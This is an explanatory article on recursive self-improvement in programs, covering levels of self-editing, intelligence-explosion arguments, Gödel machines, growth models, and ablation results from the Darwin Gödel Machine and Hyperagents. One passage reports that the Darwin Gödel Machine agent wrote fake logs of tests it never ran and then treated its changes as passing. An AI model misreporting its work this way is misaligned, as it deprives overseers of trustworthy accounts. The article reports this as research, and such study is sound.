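# Self-improvement as a source of open-ended growth in programs, and how it can be removed or lost

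## What does it mean for a program to improve its own learning?

In computing, self-improvement means a program making lasting changes to itself that raise its later performance. Recursive self-improvement is the narrower case in which the changes also make the program better at producing further improvements. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed evolutionary search over learning procedures, as well as the solutions they find, in 1987. Working systems are much newer. For *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched a large preprint server in mid-October 2026 for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173, 153 of them from 2026.

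Many of the new systems are language-model agents. A language model is a neural network that produces text, and its weights are the numbers that hold what it learned in training. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use the word "agent" only for a model that runs in a loop. The model takes in the current state (a file, an error message), chooses an action (run a command, edit the file), and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Everything built around the model to make this work, including the standing instructions, tools, stored memory and control code, is called the harness.

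The harness is ordinary text and code, so an agent with an editing tool can rewrite it. In most current experiments with self-editing agents, only the harness changes and the weights stay frozen, so any gain has to come from making better use of the same model. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, include this division between harness and weights in their definition. According to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), the practical reason for it is that a harness edit requires few resources and works immediately. Retraining the weights is also widely studied. Of the 1,250 papers that Chen, Wang and Qu sorted, 340 concern systems that train on their own data or feedback, and 393 concern systems that improve while in use.

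### One program at four levels

One example is an agent that repairs software. A user gives it a code repository and a description of a fault, and it returns a patch. Tests then check whether the patch works.

At level one, the agent only does the job. It may draft a patch, run the tests, read the error and try again, but it retains nothing from this when the job ends, so the next user gets the same agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) grades claims about learning machines from L0 to L3 and puts this kind of adaptation at L0.

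At level two, the agent learns by a fixed rule that people wrote. Suppose that after each failed job it adds a line to a notes file about what went wrong, and before each new job it loads the ten lines that best match that job. The notes grow, but the rule for writing and choosing them stays the same. Ordinary neural network training also belongs at this level, because it changes the weights but not the update rule.

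At level three, a fixed improver changes the learning rule. The improver is the part of a system that proposes and makes changes to the system, and the task agent is the part that does the scored work, which here is repairing. Suppose the improver reviews a month of failed jobs, finds that notes from one project mislead the agent in another, and rewrites the rule so that every note includes its project's name. The agent now learns better, but the improver still works exactly as it did at the start, by reading the failures, picking one fault and writing one edit.

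At level four, the improver can also edit itself. It might add a record of which earlier edits raised the score, then use that record to choose better edits. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a program with this freedom added a score tracker of roughly this sort.

Real systems fall at different points across the upper levels, and some fall between levels. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares STOP, which edits its own code-improving program, with AIDE², which accumulates rewrites of an inner research agent while the outer improver stays fixed throughout the main run. The system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) falls somewhere between levels three and four. It is a coding agent that edits its own code, so a version that codes better also edits itself better. But a handwritten step that the agent cannot change uses the logs to select what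 the agent should improve next. The design also depends on the task and the self-editing happening to require the same skill. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that got better at writing poetry would not thereby get better at rewriting its own code.

The levels record which parts can change, but a change isn't always an improvement. A polymorphic computer virus, for example, alters its own code without necessarily becoming more capable. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), following a classification by Roman Yampolskiy, therefore classes it as self-modification, a step below self-improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng make a similar point about the top level, noting that an editable improver is not necessarily more effective. The L3 grade in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* requires evidence that the revised improver produces larger gains than the old one from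 the same starting point.

### The regress of improvers

Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

X(k+1) = I(k)[ X(k); Φ(k) ]

X(k) is version k of what is being improved, Φ(k) is the feedback on it (test results, logs, a reviewer's verdict), and I(k) is the process that uses both to produce X(k+1). At level two, X is the notes file and I is the learning rule. At level three, X is the learning rule and I is the improver. In both cases I is outside X, so repeating the process never changes I.

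Adding a second improver to improve the first only moves the problem up a level, because the second improver is itself fixed. A third could improve the second, but however many levels are added, nothing in the system can edit the code at the top, and everything below it can improve only in the ways that code allows. Zhang and colleagues call this an infinite regress of meta-levels.

The solution is to put I inside X, so that the task agent and the improver are parts of a single program that can edit all of its own files. Version 1 runs its improver, which reads the program's source, including the improver's own code, and writes a changed copy, version 2. If the change touched the improver, version 2 will write version 3 by a different method from the one that produced version 2. The running version edits a copy that takes over afterwards, so there is no paradox. Each version can improve the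 improver in its successor, so no further improver is needed. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial, also includes the improver in the program being improved.

This ends the regress of improvers, but some parts of the system remain fixed. In the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the program could not alter the language model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing which version to build on. They concede that every implemented system has fixed parts, down to its hardware, and claim only to have widened what the program can change. The frozen model matters most here because the improver's code may change completely while the network that reads the logs and generates the edits stays the same.

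### Words borrowed from evolution

A program that writes changed copies of itself resembles a living thing that reproduces, and the field takes much of its vocabulary from biology. Variation is the difference between a copy, or child, and its original. For example, one child of the repair agent gets a new search tool, and another gets a longer set of instructions. Inheritance means that a child keeps whatever the edit did not change. Selection is any process by which some versions leave more descendants than others. A lineage is a program together with all its descendants.

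Fitness has two meanings. For digital organisms that copy themselves inside a computer's memory, it is the number of descendants a program leaves. In an engineered search, it is usually the score that determines how many descendants a program leaves, such as the share of faults repaired. The two can differ. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite work on self-modifying coding agents in which an agent's benchmark score diverged from the performance of its descendants.

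In engineering, an archive is a store of earlier versions of a program that can be used to produce new ones. It lets the search go back to, for example, a mediocre version from fifty rounds ago whose odd design turns out to be a good starting point. It also protects against bad edits, any one of which can spoil everything that follows if each version replaces the last.

The rule that picks parents from the archive has to balance favoring versions with high scores against trying those with few children. In the main experiments of *Hyperagents*, each version's weight is the product of two factors. One is 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))), where a is the version's score and m is the average of the three best scores so far. The other is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of working children the version already has. If m is 0.5, a version that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or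 0.10. With the same m, a version that scores only 0.3 but has no children gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent.

Unlike genetic mutation, which occurs without regard to its effects, the improver writes changes deliberately, using evidence from past failures. At level four, the child also inherits the improver. Selection then acts on the source of variation as well as on its products, so it could strengthen or weaken that source.

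### Open-endedness

Biological evolution seems to keep producing new things without heading toward a final state. Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike processes in software, called this open-endedness, but for a long time the word had no agreed definition. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed a precise one, under which a system is open-ended from the point of view of an observer if and only if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable.

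To make this exact, they give the observer a statistical model that predicts the system's products. The model's error is ℓ(t, T) when it has seen everything up to time t and predicts the product at a later time T, and E denotes the average over chance.

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops watching at t will always meet something harder to predict further on.
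- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Watching for longer makes any given future product easier to predict.

Novelty and learnability each rule out cases that the other allows. A television showing random static is learnable, but it stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of the static. If somebody keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, each switch may surprise the observer, but the sequence isn't learnable because earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

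Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. A system that designs aircraft may be open-ended to an engineering student, but not to a mouse, which could not learn from the designs, or to a far more advanced engineer, who would find nothing new in them. AdA, an agent trained on a vast family of simulated tasks, gained new abilities that began to level off after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended with a time horizon of one month. Every experiment has a time horizon, so it can at best show that growth had not stopped by the time the experiment ended.

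The definition of open-endedness doesn't mention self-editing, and some systems are open-ended without editing themselves. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended over its training. Successive versions found moves that experts thought improbable, and even after experts learned from those moves, later versions could still beat them. AlphaGo's designers wrote its learning procedure, and AlphaGo never altered it. POET, another of their examples, evolves simulated terrains alongside the agents that learn to cross them, without any program rewriting itself. Small random changes keep the terrains both new and intelligible until the agents can solve every terrain the system can describe.

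A program can also edit itself forever without open-ended growth. If a repair agent rewrites its instructions to favour short patches one day and long patches the next, its edits will never stop, but they will be predictable after the first week. Zhang and colleagues provide a less artificial case. They ran their self-editing program without an archive, though each version could still rewrite its own improver. After 100 rounds, the median test score over five runs, on predicting which research papers a conference would accept, was zero, compared with 0.71 for the full system. The uncertainty around that zero was wide, and a flat score doesn't prove that the code contained nothing new, but the freedom to self-edit was not enough to produce steady growth.

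Open-ended growth in capability requires more than Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, because novel and learnable products need not be more capable. Chen, Wang and Qu use "open-ended" differently, for self-improvement that also modifies its own criteria or machinery, with no fixed outside standard. Their usage would settle by definition whether open-ended growth requires self-editing, which ought to be settled by experiment.

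### Three claims to test

The idea that self-improvement drives open-ended growth bundles together several claims that call for different evidence.

One claim is that self-improvement sustains growth. The natural check is a frozen-improver run, which keeps the improver as it was at the start while letting the rest of the system change. If the unrestricted system keeps improving after the one with the frozen improver has levelled off, being able to change the improver helped. This does not show that the later improver is better than the earlier one, because by then the two runs are working on different programs. To compare the improvers, Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a swap test, which gives both the same starting system and the same budget.

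Another claim is that hard-wired parts, which a system cannot change, hold back its growth. Researchers can test this by varying the suspected part. AdA gives a small example. Both a larger network and a larger set of tasks let the agent cope with a wider range of environments, which suggests that its plateau came partly from limits its designers had set. This claim could be true even if self-improvement contributed nothing, since a system with a fixed improver can also run out of tasks.

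The remaining claim is that the capacity for self-improvement can be removed or lost. An experimenter can remove it by freezing the improver, but it can also be lost through selection, without an experimenter. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and the ability to produce better descendants may take time and risk bad edits now for a benefit that arrives generations later. A locked copy, a descendant that only produces exact copies of itself, avoids both drawbacks. A lineage that owes all its past growth to self-improvement might therefore still end up consisting only of locked copies.

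## Why expect self-improvement to keep capability growing?

The best-known argument is a few lines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), an essay by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

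Those few lines skip most of the steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled them in, and in slightly simplified form the premises are these:

1. There will be a machine that is more intelligent than its makers by some margin.
2. A machine that beats its maker by that margin can build a successor that beats it by the same margin, and it will do so unless something gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.
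3. Enough steps of that size add up to intelligence far beyond the human level.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that each machine can build a better one. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could be false because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems aren't always better designers, or because returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if these gains continued forever, intelligence would level off only about 21% above the starting point.

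Chalmers shows that the argument works for any ability, not just intelligence, that grows together with the ability to build systems that have more of it. Programming is a plausible candidate. The argument can also start well below the human level. In this form it applies to today's self-editing coding agents, and it shares an assumption with the Darwin Gödel Machine, that a program which gets better at its task also gets better at improving itself.

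### From an informal argument to the Gödel machine

Good described no mechanism. Schmidhuber (2017) called the passage "informal remarks" and listed his own concrete algorithms alongside it, beginning with his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). In the thesis, he made a different case for self-improvement. He argued that no small set of algorithms can capture learning, because each domain needs its own strategies. A learner should therefore treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. It should also apply its strategies to themselves, so that improvement doesn't stop at that first meta-level, under some evolutionary pressure that keeps the results useful. Schmidhuber had little evidence for this approach. He conceded that the experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference and that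 the available computers were far too weak to make one likely.

Schmidhuber (2003) formalized the idea in *Gödel Machines*. The machine starts with a program that includes a proof searcher and a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The program also contains axioms, which are formal statements describing the hardware, the environment's possible behavior, the resources each action uses and the program's own code.

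A utility function defines what counts as better. A typical one is the expected total reward from the present moment t to the end of the machine's life at T:

u(t) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Computing time has a cost in this sum, so a long search for a small gain can be a bad choice.

The proof searcher runs short programs that write proofs, giving each a share of time in proportion to a preset probability, so that none is ever ruled out. Each program can write a candidate replacement for the machine's software and then try to prove that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the present software and continuing to search. As soon as the searcher finds such a proof, the machine switches. The replacement may overwrite anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

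The design is powerful because it compares switching with searching further. Continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof that switching now is better also proves that waiting isn't worthwhile. Since u counts all future reward, the proof also covers how this rewrite affects every later one. Some proofs would be easy. To justify doubling the speed of one of its own subroutines, the machine doesn't have to calculate either utility. It only has to show that the time saved over its life exceeds the time needed for the edit.

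However, the guarantee is about reward, and more reward doesn't always require more capability. Schmidhuber notes that if an environment rewards repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher it uses to improve itself.

Nobody had implemented a Gödel machine when Chalmers wrote in 2010, and there are several obstacles. One is that the search can be very slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher takes longer than the best proof-writing program by a factor of up to about 1/P, where P is the probability preset for that program. For a program of 100 binary instructions, P can be 2^(−100), which makes the factor about 10^30. The machine might find a faster searcher, but it must first prove that the new searcher is useful. Another obstacle is Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic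 contains true statements that it can't prove, so the machine must ignore some rewrites that would help.

The axioms are probably the biggest difficulty for a language-model agent. To add a sentence to its instructions, the repair agent would have to prove that the sentence will make a neural network write better patches for faults that users have not yet reported. The network's arithmetic is easy to write down as axioms, but nobody has axioms about future users that are strong enough for such a proof, and a better theorem prover would not supply them.

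According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), practical systems have given up the Gödel machine's proofs and rely on statistical estimates or benchmark scores. Testing a rewrite is far easier than proving it useful, but a test shows only how the rewrite did on the tasks tested. Without the proofs, these systems lose the Gödel machine's guarantee about all later rewrites, which was the formal reason to expect that one improvement would prepare the way for the next.

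### The growth equation

Good's argument leaves open how fast capability would grow. Many recent models begin with one equation:

dC/dt = aC^p

C is capability, dC/dt is its growth rate, and a sets the overall speed. The exponent p describes how current capability affects further growth. It is 1 if doubling C doubles the growth rate, below 1 if the rate less than doubles, and above 1 if the rate more than doubles. The table shows how p affects growth in a system that starts at C = 1 with a = 1 per year.

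| p | C after t years | Years taken by the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1, 2, 4 |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 1 | e^t | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 |

If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, doublings speed up so much that infinitely many fit into a finite time. For p = 2, the formula reaches infinity after one year.

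Growth never stops in any of these rows. Even at p = 0, where a system gains nothing from being more capable, its capability eventually passes every level. So the equation can show when self-improvement would speed up growth, but not that growth must end without it. A plateau requires an added braking term. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the standard example, dC/dt = aC − aC²/K, in which growth looks exponential while C is small and C levels off at K.

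Ord also shows that the equation makes infinite growth look too easy. Real improvement comes in rounds, with each system building its successor. If rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Capability can then grow faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the rounds keep shrinking towards zero quickly enough. In a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of their own hardware in two years, then in one, then in six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. Few researchers expect any such process to reach infinity. Ord thinks it far more likely that the rounds reach a minimum length and that capability later approaches a ceiling.

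The value of p also depends on how one measures capability. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating scale. Ord points out that the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. A claim that returns are rising or falling therefore means little without a reason to prefer one scale.

### Adding up the gains

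Suppose an improver that never changes makes the easiest edits first, raising a score by 8 points in the first round, 4 in the second, 2 in the third, and so on. The total gain levels off, approaching 8/(1 − 1/2) = 16 points.

If the improver becomes one and a half times as effective each round, each gain is 0.5 × 1.5, or three quarters, of the last. The 0.5 is there because the remaining edits still get harder at the same rate, which alone would halve each gain. The gains are 8, 6, 4.5 and so on, and the total approaches 8/(1 − 3/4) = 32. Self-improvement has doubled the final level but hasn't removed the limit. To stop the gains from shrinking, the improver would have to double in effectiveness every round. It would then add 8 points each time, and the total would grow without limit.

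When each gain is a constant fraction of the last, the total is always bounded. But if the gains shrink by a smaller fraction each round, the total can grow without limit. Gains of 8, 8/2, 8/3, 8/4 and so on fall towards zero, yet their total passes 32 in round 31 and 64 in round 1,674. This growth is mathematically open-ended, though anyone watching after the first few dozen rounds would probably call it a plateau.

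This series also begins with 8 and 4, like the fixed improver's. Ord concludes that, in general, returns over a finite period can't show which kind of process is under way. So neither the falling gains per round measured in some experiments nor a few rounds of steady gains can prove whether there is a ceiling.

Growth in the example depends on whether the improver gets better faster than the remaining work gets harder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the same condition into a continuous model with delays. In that model, a small boost to capability amplifies itself only if the feedback from it outweighs the productivity lost to harder problems. Even then, the result is local and doesn't imply that total capability will grow indefinitely.

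### Do improvements get harder to find?

Most industries have needed an ever-growing research effort to keep progress steady. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from fields as different as agriculture and semiconductors. In these fields, a 1% increase in accumulated technology raises the rate of new discoveries by well under 1% when the number of researchers stays the same. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1%.

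AI research has a second source of feedback, because better algorithms produce more capable models and those models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues add the two effects together in their model. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by 0.5% directly and by another 0.3% through better models. The sum, 0.8, takes the place of p in the growth equation, so progress slows in percentage terms. If the contribution from better models were 0.6, the sum would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate without more people or computing power.

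Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They derive this threshold from two other estimates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return to research of about 1. A 1% gain in efficiency raises capability, measured as the exponential of the index, by about 6.5%. The productivity gain per point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report.

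So the feedback is currently too weak, but they find that it has been getting stronger and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. The speed-ups behind the estimate are largely self-reported, from 1.4 to 2 times in one survey of technical workers up to about 4 times in one developer's account of its own model. Crossing the threshold would mean that progress accelerates, but below it, progress in their model slows without ending.

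Researchers who work on self-improvement disagree about its prospects. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Schmidhuber names the speed of light and the available computing power as the only limits. The computer scientist Jeff Clune thinks that solutions to all the obstacles exist and need only refinement, and puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clune has a financial interest in this optimism, having co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build such systems. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on the subject, is more doubtful. Yang says that people still decide which part of the code a system should improve, and that a system may stall after one round if it can't tell whether its new version is better. The disagreement is mostly about whether people can remove the remaining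 obstacles, and present failures don't show whether they can.

### Fixed models, compute and data

The self-editing agents described earlier usually change their harness and leave the language model frozen. Ord expects the gains from this kind of loop to run out quickly. An agent that keeps redesigning the code around itself can finish a round in seconds, but that code is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang note that the gains from Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, level off after a few rounds.

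A formula from Cunningham and colleagues shows why a single fixed part can limit growth so much. If a job has two necessary steps and the resources they use add up, then overall efficiency A satisfies 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the steps. If each step takes an hour, a program that makes only one step ever faster can bring the total down from two hours to just over one, but never below one. The early gains might look like the start of an explosion, and then they would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Growth would start again if the program could also improve the other step, which is a reason to expect more from systems that can edit more of themselves.

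Compute could limit AI research as a whole. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If testing new ideas requires that much compute, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for it. If better judgement can replace many of the experiments, compute matters less. One attempt to measure how far research labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

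A shortage of data could also limit capability growth. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't be endlessly novel to an observer who can model that dataset. A system can generate its own training data, but models trained repeatedly on their own output tend to lose variety, a process known as model collapse. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that most progress in algorithms consists of getting more out of the same data, in which case a shortage might never limit growth.

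Chen, Wang and Qu conclude from their survey that open-ended self-improvement is still limited by compute, by collapse and by the need for some outside check on quality. None of these limits has to be permanent, because a company can buy more chips, collect new data or train another model. But the growth that follows is then only partly due to the program's own self-improvement, since the company's intervention raised the limit.

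### Other explanations of open-ended growth

A learner with a fixed method can keep improving if its problems keep changing. POET evolves terrains together with the agents that cross them, and periodically moves agents from one terrain to another. Some agents eventually cross terrains that they could not have learned to cross by training directly on them, because a skill learned on another terrain provides the missing step. New tasks and better learning may also work together. Clune, one of POET's creators, has proposed "AI-generating algorithms" that would search for network designs, learning algorithms and training environments together. If such a system kept growing, we could not tell from the growth alone which of the three was responsible.

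Accumulated knowledge is another possible source of continued growth. Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, saves each skill that works as a piece of code and combines saved skills into harder ones, without changing the language model's weights. Hughes and colleagues see science similarly, as a simple cycle of hypothesis, experiment and record that has produced centuries of discoveries. But a growing store of knowledge helps only if the learner can keep and use it. Their example is a person who reads ever harder encyclopedia articles but can't follow the one on the chain rule after forgetting what a derivative is.

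Knowledge and self-improvement overlap. An agent's notes about software faults are knowledge of its task, but notes about which self-edits have worked, like the record kept at level four, change how the improver behaves even if its code stays the same. An experiment therefore doesn't fully freeze the improver if it freezes the code but leaves such notes in place.

More compute may explain much of the recent growth in AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. On those figures, hardware and spending account for somewhat more than half of the growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, as a much higher estimate suggests, they would account for more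 than half. Compute can also grow through a feedback loop that doesn't require a better improver, in which better models bring in more money to buy chips, and the chips are used to train better models.

Fast growth is poor evidence for self-improvement. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, extra computing power can speed up a system whose feedback is too weak to sustain itself, and a system with strong feedback may still be growing slowly. Rapid growth in compute also doesn't guarantee rapid growth in capability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers the case in which every equal step in capability takes a fixed multiple of the compute needed for the step before. Exponential growth in compute would then produce only linear growth in capability.

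### Which side does biological evolution support?

Evolution has gone on producing new forms for more than three billion years, and both views can claim it.

The case for self-improvement starts with biology, where organisms inherit part of the machinery that produces variation. Genes encode the enzymes that copy and repair DNA, so the mutation rate can itself evolve. Sexual reproduction, which mixes the genes of two parents, appeared long after the first cells. Gene duplication leaves a spare copy that can change while the original keeps working, and in animals with modular bodies a single mutation can alter one part without damaging the rest. Biologists call the capacity to produce useful heritable variation evolvability. It has changed greatly since the first cells, and evolution has become better at producing improvements as a result.

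The opposing case is that evolution's basic procedure has hardly changed. Mutations still arise without regard to whether they will be useful, selection still acts on the results, and nearly all life uses the same genetic code. But the problems kept changing, because each new species became food, a competitor or a host for others. Hughes and colleagues list four conditions for open-ended evolution that Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed in 2014. Individuals must meet some minimum standard to reproduce, evolution must create new ways of meeting it, individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and the way organisms are encoded must not limit their complexity. None of these conditions requires organisms to get better at producing variation.

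Evolution counts strongly against the version of the self-improvement view in which growth needs an improver that understands what it is changing. Chalmers accepts evolution only as an "indirect" example of systems creating more intelligent systems, because it works through reproduction and selection, without a designer. But evolution doesn't count against the weaker view that growth would have stopped if the machinery of variation had stayed as it was in the first cells. Evolvability and the environment changed together, and the history of life contains no case in which one of them stayed fixed for comparison. A frozen-improver run can supply that comparison for programs.

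## What happens when the improver is frozen during a run?

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for a self-editing coding agent of the same name. The first version is deliberately simple, with a frozen language model, a short instruction and two tools. One tool runs commands. The other displays files and can change a file only by overwriting all of it. This starting agent is the first entry in the archive, and every later version descends from it.

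### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Each round of the search has four steps.

1. The system draws a parent from the archive by a rule that gives every version some chance.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, worded like a request that a user might post on a software project. The parent then carries out the request on a copy of its own code, just as it would work on anyone else's.
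3. The edited copy, now the child, attempts ten coding tasks. Children that do well enough go on to more tasks, up to 200 for the strongest versions on one of the two benchmarks.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

The outside test in step 3 matters because the agent's own account of its work is unreliable. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, the agent sometimes wrote a fake log of tests it had never run. The log then became part of the agent's input, and the agent wrongly concluded that its changes had passed.

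A child that gains a tool for replacing single lines instead of whole files should make fewer mistakes both when it repairs a user's program and when it writes the next child.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of real faults reported in Python projects, and Polyglot's tasks mostly involve writing short programs in several languages. The best version's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. On Polyglot it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark.

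Many of the successful edits were ordinary engineering. They let the agent view part of a file, replace a chosen piece of text, make several attempts at a task and have a second model pick the best attempt. Some of these edits also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the same model's score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8% with the evolved agent.

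The table compares the full system with three restricted versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Frozen improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest-scoring version always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the frozen-improver run, the starting agent makes every edit for all 80 rounds. The code it edits still accumulates changes, because each child inherits the tools and instructions its ancestors gained. But no version can use those gains to write its own children.

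Freezing the improver lowered the final score by 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. Sakana AI describes the frozen version as performing "far worse", but it achieved about three fifths of the full system's improvement on both benchmarks (19 of 30 points and 14 of 24). The course of the runs is better evidence for self-improvement than the final scores. The frozen version improved in the early rounds and then quickly tapered off, while the full system went on finding better agents. This is the expected pattern if an editable improver sustains growth, but the runs lasted only 80 rounds, so the full system might have levelled off later.

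The archive made a larger difference than the editable improver. Without an archive, the system could still rewrite its improver in every round, yet it gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. One bad edit made every later improvement harder. Even with an archive, always choosing the highest-scoring parent lowered performance about as much as freezing the improver did. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two versions that scored below their parents, and a search that always chose the current top scorer would probably have abandoned them.

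Zhang, Hu and colleagues also measured the share of children that could still do basic code editing on SWE-bench. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% with the frozen improver, so later improvers seem to have produced working children more often. The frozen improver had to overwrite whole files throughout the run, which may explain part of the gap. But the share was also 32.5% in the run without an archive, where the improver could change. So letting the improver change wasn't enough by itself to raise the share.

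These numbers are less certain than they look. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot gave a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but each restricted version has only one score. The 10-point gap on Polyglot amounts to five of the 50 tasks. The search also chose its best agent by its score on those tasks, which favours agents that scored well by chance. The starting agent scored about the same on the 50 tasks as on the whole benchmark, while the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks and 30.7% on the whole benchmark. Chance probably raised the score of the frozen version's best agent too, and its 28.0% comes only from the 50 tasks.

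### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents*, a follow-up to the Darwin Gödel Machine, makes the whole improver editable, including the step that chooses what to improve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, that step is handwritten.

In the first version of the new program, the task agent just makes a single call to a language model and returns the answer. The improver gets a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left, but it has to work out for itself what to read and change.

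On coding tasks, this extra freedom brought no visible advantage. The new system went from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full Polyglot benchmark, while its predecessor, the Darwin Gödel Machine, reached 0.307 with the same models and number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues reasonably call the two improvements comparable, since the new system had no handwritten advice about coding. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MetaShare*, rebuilt the loop with a newer model as the improver and got a median of 0.28 over five runs. This supports the full system's score but doesn't show what effect freezing the improver has. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) found a leak in both systems' Polyglot set-up, through the version history left in the agent's workspace, though the older models may not have exploited it.

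The main comparison uses two tasks outside ordinary coding benchmarks, and each run works on both at once. In paper review, the program reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour as it learns. During the search, the function must make the robot walk forward. In the final test, the program must write a new one that makes the robot raise its torso as high as possible. Jumping scores better than standing tall, which earns only a fair score.

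Zhang and colleagues ran each version five times for 100 rounds and tested the best agent from each run on tasks that the search had not used. The table gives the median scores, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Frozen improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
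| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

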